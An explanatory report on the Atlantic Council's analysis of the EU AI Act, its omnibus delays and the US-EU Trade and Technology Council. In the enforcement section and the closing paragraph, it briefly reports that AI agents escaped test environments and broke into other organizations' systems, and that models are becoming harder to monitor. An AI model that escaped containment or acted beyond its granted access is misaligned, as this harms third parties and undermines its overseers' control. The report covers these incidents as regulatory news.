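# The Atlantic Council on Transatlantic AI Governance and the EU AI Act

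## What is the Atlantic Council, and which European AI rules does it write about?

The Atlantic Council, founded in 1961, is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, DC, that works on relations between the United States and its allies. Its staff and fellows publish papers, host meetings of officials and executives, and comment on the news. In recent years many of them have written about the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to how risky a use or model is. They often discuss how the law affects US-EU relations and American companies that sell in Europe.

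In its policy on intellectual independence, the Atlantic Council describes its mission as "renewing the Atlantic community" and improving the world through cooperation with friends and allies. The introduction to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* states as fact, true since the American Revolution, that "The United States is stronger with allies and partners." The Council therefore takes close US–European ties as its starting point, and its papers tend to focus more on how the two sides could bring their rules together than on whether they should.

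### Units and authors

The Europe Center handles diplomacy and trade, and it treats the EU AI Act mostly as an issue between trading partners. According to the same *Annual Report 2025/2026*, it held more than two hundred events in 2025 and published more than a hundred reports and commentaries, on subjects from Ukraine to tariffs. It does its digital work through the Transatlantic Digital Marketplace Initiative, which the Atlantic Council set up in 2015 to improve US–EU understanding on digital policy. The Initiative hosts officials from both sides in public events and off-the-record sessions, and runs simulations that introduce national security experts to digital issues. Its recent subjects include transatlantic data flows, competition policy, digital sovereignty (the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology) and the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for US and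 EU officials that began in 2021.

The technology programs are in a separate part of the organization. In May 2024 the Atlantic Council (2024) grouped five of them as the Atlantic Council Technology Programs, led by Graham Brookie. One is the GeoTech Center, which works on technology policy and tries to connect technologists with policymakers. Its outlook is strongly American. In June 2026 the Council's Commission on AI, a GeoTech project, published a plan for US leadership in AI, covering innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and allies. The Atlantic Council (2026) drew seven principles from the plan, including "American strength scales with allies."

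The Democracy + Tech Initiative takes human rights as its starting point for studying how governments and companies fund, build and govern the technology people use to communicate. It grew out of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a Council unit that exposes disinformation campaigns. The 2024 announcement lists the lab and the Initiative as separate programs, but the Atlantic Council's *Democracy + Tech Initiative* page still places the Initiative inside the lab.

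Four authors recur. Frances Burwell, a distinguished fellow at the Europe Center, directs the Transatlantic Digital Marketplace Initiative and was a Council vice president until January 2017. Kenneth Propp, a nonresident senior fellow at the same center, teaches EU law at Georgetown University and was legal counselor at the US Mission to the EU from 2011 to 2015. Konstantinos Komaitis, a senior fellow with the Democracy + Tech Initiative, leads the Council's work on global digital governance from Geneva. According to his biography, he was previously a senior director at the Internet Society, where he worked on internet governance. Mark Scott, a senior fellow in the same initiative, compares digital rules across jurisdictions and was previously Politico's chief technology correspondent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mark Scott* page.

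### Four kinds of publication

How much weight a claim deserves depends a good deal on where it was published. The quickest format is the collected expert reaction, in which several people each write a few paragraphs on a piece of news. *Experts react*, by Burwell, Brookie and colleagues, appeared in December 2023, within days of the political deal on the EU AI Act. Its seven contributions show how much the units' interests differ. Burwell saw a marker for how democracies should treat AI, Komaitis worried about exemptions that police could abuse, and Trisha Ray of the GeoTech Center wanted stricter reporting on the energy that large models consume. Nobody outside the negotiations had a final text. Rose Jackson, the director of the Democracy + Tech Initiative, warned in the same piece that "We don't actually know exactly what is in" the law, and Brookie made much the same point. Reactions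 like these are good evidence of what experts expected that week, but a poor guide to what the law contains.

Issue briefs are slower and make one sustained argument. Antonio Calcara's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) states its conclusions first, then examines US export controls (government limits on selling goods such as advanced AI chips abroad) and their effect on Europe. Readers can check the government statements, news reports and academic articles cited in its footnotes, but the interpretation of the US government's real aims is Calcara's own.

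The long reports come mainly from Burwell and Propp, who wrote about digital sovereignty in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The latest, *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026), updates the earlier two and has 125 notes and seven recommendations. The notes cite EU documents, press coverage, papers from other institutes and a consultancy's study that Google helped produce. This format is good for tracing how a policy developed, and returning to the same subject lets readers see where Burwell and Propp changed their minds. Despite the extensive notes, the recommendations are still the judgment of two experienced people.

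*The US-EU Trade and Technology Council* (Rodríguez and Burwell, 2023) draws on workshop discussions organized by the Atlantic Council and the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels. The two organizations planned two workshops on each of three topics: trade and supply chains, data and technology, and the green transition. Rodríguez and Burwell added interviews and their own research. They write that "stakeholders" wanted the Trade and Technology Council to take on domestic regulation, but they do not list the participants or count how many held that view. The paper is therefore evidence that the view came up in the discussions, but not of how common it was elsewhere.

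The Council does not normally speak as an institution in any of these four formats. *Digital Sovereignty in Practice* (Burwell and Propp, 2022) carries the standard notice that the authors alone are responsible for the paper, and that the Council and its donors neither determine nor necessarily endorse its conclusions.

### Money and outside posts

The Council names most of its donors and sorts them by size of gift. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) covers cash support for the calendar year 2025. The US Departments of Defense and State each gave at least $1 million, and so did the embassy of the United Arab Emirates. Several companies with a direct stake in European AI rules also appear:

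- Amazon Web Services, $500,000 to $999,999
- Google, $250,000 to $499,999
- Amazon.com, Meta and Microsoft, $100,000 to $249,999 each
- Nvidia, $50,000 to $99,999

These six entries total between $1.1 million and $2.35 million. Seven donors of $50,000 or more are anonymous. The list does not link gifts to projects, so it does not show who paid for the work on the EU AI Act. The acknowledgments in the 2026 digital sovereignty report list three colleagues and no funder.

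The Atlantic Council does, however, have an independence policy, and it states that every donor agreement leaves it with "full intellectual independence and content control". Management and a committee of the board must both approve money from foreign governments, and the Council then discloses the donor's name. These are sensible rules about who controls the text, but a promise about content does not settle whether money influences the choice of subjects.

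Burwell is also a senior director at McLarty Associates, a consultancy, and sits on the advisory board of Allied for Startups, according to her biography in the 2026 report. McLarty Associates is on the donor list, in the band from $25,000 to $49,999. Propp's biography describes him as someone who "advises and advocates" on data trade, privacy and other regulation. None of this shows that a client shaped any particular argument, but it is relevant when either of them recommends that Europe keep its market open to American suppliers.

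The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, a business federation, and the aircraft maker Boeing supported the European Policy Centre's share of the joint TTC project, according to a disclosure by Rodríguez and Burwell. Both backers have an interest in trade. In the disclosure, Rodríguez and Burwell state that the support is not an endorsement and that the views are their own. They name no funder there for the Atlantic Council's share.

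### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that Parliament's staff updated in October 2026, describes two separate schemes in the law, one that regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and one that regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A system is a tool that somebody uses for a purpose. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many systems. An amending law of July 2026 moved several start dates, and the Act now takes full effect in 2028.

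The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices at the top level, which the law bans. They include social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The 2026 amendment added this ban, with a starting date of 2 December 2026. The law firm Abreu Advogados counts it as two bans in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), so totals differ between guides.

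High-risk systems rank just below the banned ones. They are AI systems used in an area the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or policing, or as a safety part of a regulated product. The European Commission gives exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Companies may sell these systems only if they meet duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, chiefly to tell people when they are dealing with a machine or looking at AI-generated material. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the law firm COBALT, these transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, a date that the 2026 delay for high-risk systems did not change. Everything else is minimal risk, and the Act adds no specific obligations for it. Most AI systems are limited or minimal risk.

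Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on general-purpose AI models to the Commission's original proposal during the negotiations. They had in mind large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and those of the French company Mistral. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

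The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It also covers importers, distributors and business users. This reach is why a Washington think tank takes such an interest in it. The penalties are large enough to matter even to the biggest firms. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*), and large companies face the higher of the two. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

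### One product, several sets of duties

If a company in Ohio sells résumé-ranking software to a Dutch employer, the Act covers the company because it has placed a system on the EU market. The employer also has duties as the business user, and cannot pass all of them to the seller.

Ranking résumés is high-risk under the AI Act, not banned, and the European Commission uses a nearly identical product as an example. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) lists duties for hiring tools that include regular checks for bias and safety risks, technical records, and a qualified person's involvement in the final decision. The newspaper gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the July amendment had already moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. Mills cites a Commission estimate that compliance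 will cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

If the company added a video interview feature that scores how nervous or enthusiastic an applicant looks, the feature would fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which already applies. If it added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, the transparency duties would require it to make clear that the chatbot is a machine. The company would have no specific duties for a spam filter on the recruiter's inbox. If the ranking tool runs on a large language model from OpenAI or Google, the model's maker has to meet the rules for general-purpose models, while the Ohio company stays responsible for the hiring product it built on top.

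The maximum fine also depends on which rule the company breaks. If its worldwide turnover is €1 billion a year, selling the emotion-scoring feature could cost it up to €70 million, and failing to meet the high-risk duties for the résumé ranker, once they apply, up to €30 million.

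## What did its experts expect of the EU AI Act, and what happened?

EU negotiators reached a political deal on the EU AI Act on 8 December 2023. In the Atlantic Council's collection of reactions, Jackson and Brookie, the two contributors most cautious about the unpublished text, suggested looking for clues in two existing EU laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. That comparison suits the rules on the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose providers must assess large-scale risks much as the biggest platforms do. It suits the rules on high-risk AI systems less well, and *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework* (Scott, 2026) found those closer to the regulation of medicines and medical devices.

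Despite the missing text, Burwell and colleagues made several predictions that events have since tested.

### The same direction?

Burwell wrote that "overall, the United States and EU are headed in the same direction." President Biden had signed an executive order on AI six weeks earlier, and Burwell saw the same aspirations in it as in the Act, although only the EU had backed them with binding rules and fines. Burwell also expected the deal to lead governments to move beyond codes of conduct and voluntary guidelines.

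This was a fair description of late 2023, and it remained accurate for another year. In October 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) still described a new AI treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, as one of the first cases of formal US–EU alignment on AI regulation. It added that the treaty arguably sets only minimum standards, with few obligations.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Brookie had written in 2023 that the order "sorely needs a legislative companion in the US Congress". Congress never passed one, so a new president could undo the policy on his own. Jackson had doubted that the United States could engage meaningfully on AI rules before it passed a federal privacy law. *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026), the GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary of a conference on US and EU regulation,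 reports that the country still had no stand-alone privacy statute in June 2026.

Burwell's forecast fits some of the states better than it fits the federal government. At that conference, Joseph Dunne, a public policy researcher, observed that states had begun to legislate in ways similar to Europe. California's SB 53 requires transparency from frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act adds incident reporting, and Illinois has passed SB 315, the first US law to demand independent safety audits. These three laws overlap only partly with the Act, since they resemble its chapter on general-purpose models much more than its rules for hiring tools or credit scoring. Trump has issued an executive order that aims to override state AI laws and cut funding to states that resist.

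The main federal instrument is now a voluntary accord, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promises to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

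Three days later the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. This is consistent with what Burwell had admired in Brussels in 2023. Other think tanks divided over the accord:

- Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, for the Brookings Institution, objected that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.
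- Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the framework in many ways a positive step, with questions left open.
- The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* took a middle position: self-regulation can be effective, but it needs the government's collaboration.

The disagreement is about what happens when a company fails its audit. Under the accord as Rugaber and colleagues describe it, the failure is reported to a committee of the company's own board. An outside body with the power to punish companies would change that, and Washington had considered one. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might converge on a regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-run body that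 polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. A regulator of that kind would meet the Atlantic Council's condition, but the September accord doesn't create one.

### Police and national security

Komaitis worried that gaps in the deal could allow mass surveillance. The ban on emotion recognition did not cover the police. The ban on biometric categorization, which sorts people by traits inferred from their bodies, had exceptions for law enforcement. National security had a separate exemption.

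Propp described the same bargain more approvingly, as "a classic EU legislative compromise". Civil libertarians in Parliament wanted to prevent broad police use of facial recognition, while national governments wanted to use it live at events such as the 2024 Paris Olympics. Propp thought the exceptions they agreed on were much like those the European Commission had first proposed.

Komaitis read the deal correctly. Outside workplaces and schools, the European Commission lists emotion recognition as high-risk, not banned. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so police forces that use emotion recognition will not face those duties until December 2027. In an April 2024 article for the GeoTech Center, *EU AI Act sets the stage for global AI governance*, Elbashir (2024) also noted civil society groups' concern about a double standard, in which the law covers private companies but not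 security agencies. Neither author documented an abuse, and neither could have at that date, since the first bans took effect only in February 2025. Their point about the text stands, but the consequences they feared remain unconfirmed.

Propp also predicted that the compromise was "bound to have an impact on the US debate", as the EU's data protection law had. This prediction is too vague to test properly. The state laws Dunne compared with Europe's do not support it, because they cover frontier developers and not police cameras. Propp also saw "no realistic prospect of federal action" on police use of biometrics, which fits later federal policy better.

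### Enforcement and the omnibus

Nicole Lawler, then a program assistant at the Europe Center, gave the most specific warning in the December 2023 collection. France, Germany and Italy had lobbied to remove the duties on general-purpose models because they feared harming their startups. Lawler thought governments might enforce the act weakly to protect such interests, and that a tight EU budget could leave the Commission's new AI office short of staff. Millions of small European firms had reportedly failed to comply with the EU's data protection law years after it took effect.

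The EU did retreat, but by amending the Act rather than by enforcing it weakly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws and delay parts of the AI Act. The European Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The member states' governments gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Legislators therefore postponed the high-risk duties before any authority could enforce them.

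| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties for new systems | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
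| Commission fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't finished. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to Parliament's research service, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Trisha Ray had hoped in 2023 that the standards would cover AI's environmental harm, but no such standard has come out yet. In the same note, the research service also cites the slow creation of national authorities as a problem, and Lawler's doubts about capacity look sound on this point.

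Critics of the Act were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus delayed those demands without fixing the problem. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it doesn't seem to answer an objection to the duties themselves.

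The rules for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule. Providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement that day.

The Commission soon had cases to look into, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments during the year and broken into other organizations' systems. It asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming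 technically harder to monitor. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such testing, because it exempts research.

Lawler's fear of a toothless law has not come true for the largest American developers, though the Commission has yet to show that it can carry a case through to a penalty. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of Parliament raise a version of the staffing problem. The most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

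### A global standard?

Elbashir made the boldest forecast just after Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, expecting similar provisions "to become the de facto global standard for AI regulation". As evidence, Elbashir cited a Canadian minister who was following the Act closely while drafting a law, and the Japanese government's interest in aligning with the EU's approach.

Elbashir advised American companies to put transparency first by disclosing their use of AI, labeling AI-generated content, keeping technical documentation and reporting serious incidents. Elbashir called registering high-risk systems in the EU database and going through assessment procedures "more peripheral". That ranking is risky as legal advice, because a company must complete the required assessment before it can sell a high-risk system in the EU. But the timing worked out well, because the transparency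 duties arrived on time while the high-risk duties were delayed. Elbashir also told American policymakers to keep up international dialogue so that rules would not fragment.

Neither of the governments Elbashir named, Canada and Japan, followed the European model. Canada's AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that relies on voluntary cooperation and sets no fines. South Korea came closer to the European model, with duties for "high-impact" AI that took effect in January 2026, but its maximum fine is only about $20,000.

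The forecast was a version of the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond Europe because companies apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. The evidence is better for companies than for governments. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reported research on companies' AI governance disclosures, which found that nearly half of the companies that cited the Act had no legal obligation to follow it. This is good evidence that managers outside Europe use the Act as a reference point, but weaker evidence that they do what it requires, since a company can easily cite a law without complying with it.

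The speakers at the June 2026 conference doubted that the Act would shape rules abroad. Dunne said that the EU had conceived it to repeat the Brussels effect but thought a repeat unlikely. Andreas Jungherr, a German political scientist, called the effect "Brussels fan fiction" and, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary, saw the compliance costs of Europe's data protection law as a warning to other countries. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels renewed its push for a global AI pact after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026. This push also suggests that the market has not made the Act the world's standard, since a pact would be less urgent if it had.

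### A company that trains a medical model

Scott's April 2026 brief shows what divergence means in practice. Suppose an American company wants to train software to detect heart disease using hospital records from Ohio, Spain and Poland. The usual American method is to copy all the records into one dataset. Scott explains that three laws stand in the way of doing this in Europe.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, treats health records as especially sensitive. Personal data may leave the EU only if it will have protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements that let data flow to the United States. A third agreement is now in force, and companies can also rely on pre-approved contract terms. The third agreement is vulnerable because it depends on American oversight bodies, and in January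 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of one of them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that the dispute over the removals has reached the Supreme Court.

The European Health Data Space is a newer regulation on access to health records, and Scott expects it to take three to five years to become operational. Under it, the company would apply for permission to use the Spanish and Polish records. It would then send its model into a secure computing environment inside the EU, train it there, and take out the results without receiving copies of the records. Training a model this way across several countries' records is called federated learning.

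The AI Act then applies to the finished product. Diagnostic software of this sort is high-risk, so the company must document where its training data came from, show that it represents the patients concerned, and reduce bias. Scott writes that almost all health and pharmaceutical uses fall into this category. That is too broad, because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which may include tools used only in a drug discovery laboratory.

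Under the three laws, the company needs European data to show that its software works for European patients, but to get that data it has to give up the single pooled dataset on which its methods depend. Scott states that mixing EU and non-EU health data "will inevitably breach one, if not all three" laws. But Scott also writes in the same brief that companies may currently send EU health data to the United States if they keep the data separate and add security measures. The second statement is more careful and more reliable. Pooling is expensive and legally risky, but Scott's account does not show that every form of it is illegal.

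Scott gives companies three pieces of advice. They should design systems to meet EU rules from the start, because they cannot easily reconstruct the history of their training data later. They should invest in federated methods. They should also approach regulators early, while many details are still open, and treat compliance as an advantage over less prepared rivals. The first is sound whatever happens in Brussels. The other two assume that the new system will deliver useful data, and Scott concedes that as of early 2026 most pooling of European health data had served academic work. The brief gave August 2027 as the date for AI in regulated products, which the omnibus has since delayed by a year. Scott had expected the negotiations to last into late summer.

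### Who pays?

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act's costs may be unfair to foreign companies. US companies supply most of what the Act regulates. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Seven of the twelve developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's computing threshold for "systemic risk" are American, and one is European. Chinese chatbots have 0.03% of the European market, so their makers pay little and can spend the savings on catching up. Nagrath also objects that the EU calculates maximum fines from a company's worldwide turnover, most of which may have nothing to do with AI.

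These figures measure market share. The Act sets the same duties for the French company Mistral as for an American company with a comparable model, and American companies carry more of the total burden because they make more of the sales. Nagrath does not estimate any company's compliance costs. Scott argues that small European firms bear the heavier relative burden because large international firms can comply more easily, and that many large firms have used this advantage to hold on to their market position. The Commission's estimate of up to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems supports Scott, since a startup with ten employees would find that sum much harder to pay than Microsoft would.

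The point about fines is stronger, but the top rate of 7% of annual revenue applies only to banned practices. Nagrath gives Microsoft's annual revenue as $281.7 billion and its projected AI revenue as $13 billion. A 7% fine would be $19.7 billion, more than all of that projected AI revenue. The ceiling for general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, and European companies face the same formula.

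Nagrath is right that Chinese companies avoid most of these costs, but they do so by selling almost nothing in Europe. American companies could do the same, though the large ones have so far preferred to stay in the European market.

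## What did the Atlantic Council conclude about the US–EU Trade and Technology Council?

From 2021 to 2024, the US–EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) gave the two governments a forum for trying to narrow the differences that American companies face in Europe. The Atlantic Council's authors, who followed it closely, credited it with real progress on AI but doubted that it could affect the rules business cared about most.

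### How the forum worked

The idea for the TTC came from Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, who proposed closer cooperation to the incoming Biden administration. EU and US leaders launched it at a summit in June 2021. According to *Adaptation or Atrophy?* (Brattberg 2024), an assessment for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, the EU wanted calmer trade relations after Trump's first term and hoped to set standards for new technologies jointly. The Biden administration mainly wanted Europe's help with China. Rodríguez and Burwell add that Washington had no settled technology agenda at the time, whereas the Commission had already proposed the AI Act and its two laws on online platforms.

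The council first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) lists the co-chairs as the US secretaries of state and commerce, the US trade representative and two executive vice presidents of the Commission. Ministers met six times. Between meetings, officials in ten working groups exchanged information and prepared the next announcements. Working Group 1, on technology standards, had a subgroup on AI.

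In Pittsburgh the two sides committed to three AI projects: ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy, technologies that protect privacy, and a joint study of AI's effect on jobs. These projects produced some of the forum's most concrete results, according to Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*. The jobs study came out after the December 2022 meeting, at which the two sides agreed to test privacy technologies in health care.

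The TTC could not change either side's laws, because its co-chairs all came from the executive and neither Congress nor the European Parliament had a seat. The two sides had also agreed, as a working principle, to respect each other's regulatory autonomy. When American officials tried to raise the EU's platform laws, the Europeans repeatedly refused to discuss them in the forum. On technical standards, officials wrote in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), a one-page summary for participants, that the TTC "will not produce standards". Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, had already concluded that the forum's non-binding nature limited its impact.

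### Two successes and a dilemma

Rodríguez and Burwell published their assessment in April 2023, after three TTC ministerial meetings. They counted two successes. One was the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a non-binding statement supporting an open and free internet, which the TTC endorsed. The other was the Joint AI Roadmap, the TTC's December 2022 plan to develop shared AI terms, track risks and work on technical standards.

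The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) set up three expert groups, covering terminology, standards and tools, and risk monitoring. The two sides planned a public online collection of methods for measuring trustworthiness and a tracker of AI risks based on real incidents. They added that the choice of methods for the collection "does not constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". Rodríguez and Burwell welcomed the plan but noted that it committed the two sides to little. They wrote that the two sides praised cooperation on standards but did not promise to cooperate.

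From this record they drew three conditions for success:

- The two sides need shared aims. Both thought that AI should be trustworthy and that nobody should use it for social scoring, but they had no such agreement on data or online platforms.
- A shared outside threat helps. Rodríguez and Burwell wondered whether the TTC would have existed at all without worries about China, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine later brought the partners closer.
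- They need to act before anyone writes a law. Once a government has proposed rules, it resists changing them for a foreign partner.

The third condition explains the failure on platforms well, but it is a poor fit for the AI roadmap, which was one of the two successes. The Commission had proposed the AI Act more than a year and a half before the roadmap appeared, and Rodríguez and Burwell themselves warned that the roadmap "may even be too late". The three conditions are a sensible reading of the few cases available, but nobody has tested them as a general rule.

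Rodríguez and Burwell's main finding was that the TTC worked best on matters that needed no change in law, although its stakeholders wanted legal changes most. They thought this could end the TTC, because it would need support from business if the 2024 US election weakened its political backing. They therefore urged the TTC to start addressing regulatory differences within six months, through oversight or direct discussion. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with their third condition, because neither method would have given the co-chairs any power over a bill already before Parliament.

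The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. Make AI the test case, by agreeing on terms that work under both sides' rules.
2. Take up other subjects on which the two sides' values already align. The summary limits this to subjects with no regulation. The main text instead recommends areas where regulation is starting to align, and its example is cybersecurity, where the EU had already adopted one law and proposed another.
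3. Try one or two "moonshot" projects, such as a joint approach to the metaverse or to crowded low-earth orbits.
4. Make the special task forces report to the TTC's co-chairs. The best known dealt with the Inflation Reduction Act, the US law whose green subsidies angered Europeans.
5. Take the TTC's results to wider forums, such as the OECD and the United Nations.

The fifth recommendation had the clearest result. The United States and the EU worked on a voluntary AI code of conduct within the TTC, and Brattberg credits it with laying the foundation for the code that the G7 adopted in October 2023. The fourth seems to have produced no result. In mid-2024 Brattberg was still asking how well the separate task forces and dialogues were connected to the TTC, and made much the same recommendation again.

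### Who decides what "risk" means?

The AI test case depended largely on how the two sides defined "risk". In the roadmap, they wanted "interoperable" definitions of terms such as risk, harm, bias and safety. The wording could differ, but a company that had assessed its product in one market should be able to use the results in the other. Rodríguez and Burwell predicted that the AI Act would settle the meaning of risk in practice, since every company selling in Europe would have to follow it. They expected that the Europeans would want the TTC to follow the Act's approach, and that the Americans would have to find definitions compatible with it.

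Officials presented the first result, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, at the fourth ministerial meeting in May 2023. It defines 65 terms, and for most, the experts compared a European and an American definition, then chose one or blended the two. They took the European definition of "reliability", that a system behaves as expected even with new inputs, and the definition of "safety" in the American column, that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

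They left another 41 terms "pending" because lawmakers or other official bodies were still working on them. These included "risk," "harm" and "artificial intelligence."

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* followed in April 2024, for the last ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium. The experts added 13 terms and amended 24. They took their definition of "deep fake" from the AI Act and based their definition of "training data" on the Act's. They still did not define risk, although the European Parliament had approved the Act the month before. Rodríguez and Burwell had been right that the Act was influencing the shared vocabulary, which had come too late to influence the Act.

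The experts also reported that 24 of the original terms had drawn no comments in a public consultation, which they considered evidence of an emerging consensus. But the consultation received only 34 contributions, so the lack of comments could just as easily mean that few people were interested.

The US and EU could probably have agreed on a definition of "risk". The final Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same formula in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, though it also allows for good outcomes. The two sides differ over what a company must do about a risk. An American maker of résumé-ranking software can use NIST's framework to assess its own product, judge the risk acceptable and continue. In Europe the same product is high-risk, whatever the company's own assessment,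 because hiring is on the Act's list. Rodríguez and Burwell had named the definition of "high risk" as the crucial test for the TTC. A glossary could not settle that definition, because the list was a political choice about which uses of AI deserve legal duties.

At the last two ministerial meetings, the US and EU promised further cooperation. In January 2024 they committed to keep promoting interoperability between their approaches to AI governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Report on TTC's Trustworthy AI and Risk Management Roadmap*. In Leuven, the EU's new AI Office and the new US AI Safety Institute agreed to start a dialogue on scientific questions such as benchmarks and potential risks. This was arguably more useful than the glossary because it connected the people who would examine the most capable models.

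### Advice from Bletchley Park, and for 2025

Two later Atlantic Council publications treated the TTC as something to build on. The first came from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Andrijanič and Lawler (2023), in *Dispatch from Bletchley Park*, made three proposals:

- Allies should standardize their AI vocabulary, using the TTC roadmap as a model for countries beyond the United States and the EU.
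- Future summits should cover the "full spectrum" of harms, including disinformation and algorithmic bias, as well as the dangers of the most advanced models.
- Western governments should do more than prescribe rules to the Global South, and a country there should host a summit.

The Atlantic Council was too generous about the TTC's work on shared vocabulary. It observed that governments disagreed even about what "risk-based" means, and offered the TTC's 65 agreed definitions as a way forward without mentioning that "risk" was not among them. It also called the TTC an effective mechanism on technical standards, six months after TTC officials had told stakeholders that it would not produce any. The Council asked for a country in the Global South to host an AI summit, and India did so in February 2026. It also questioned whether advanced models were the most pressing risk, which was reasonable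 in 2023 but looks weaker after a year in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems.

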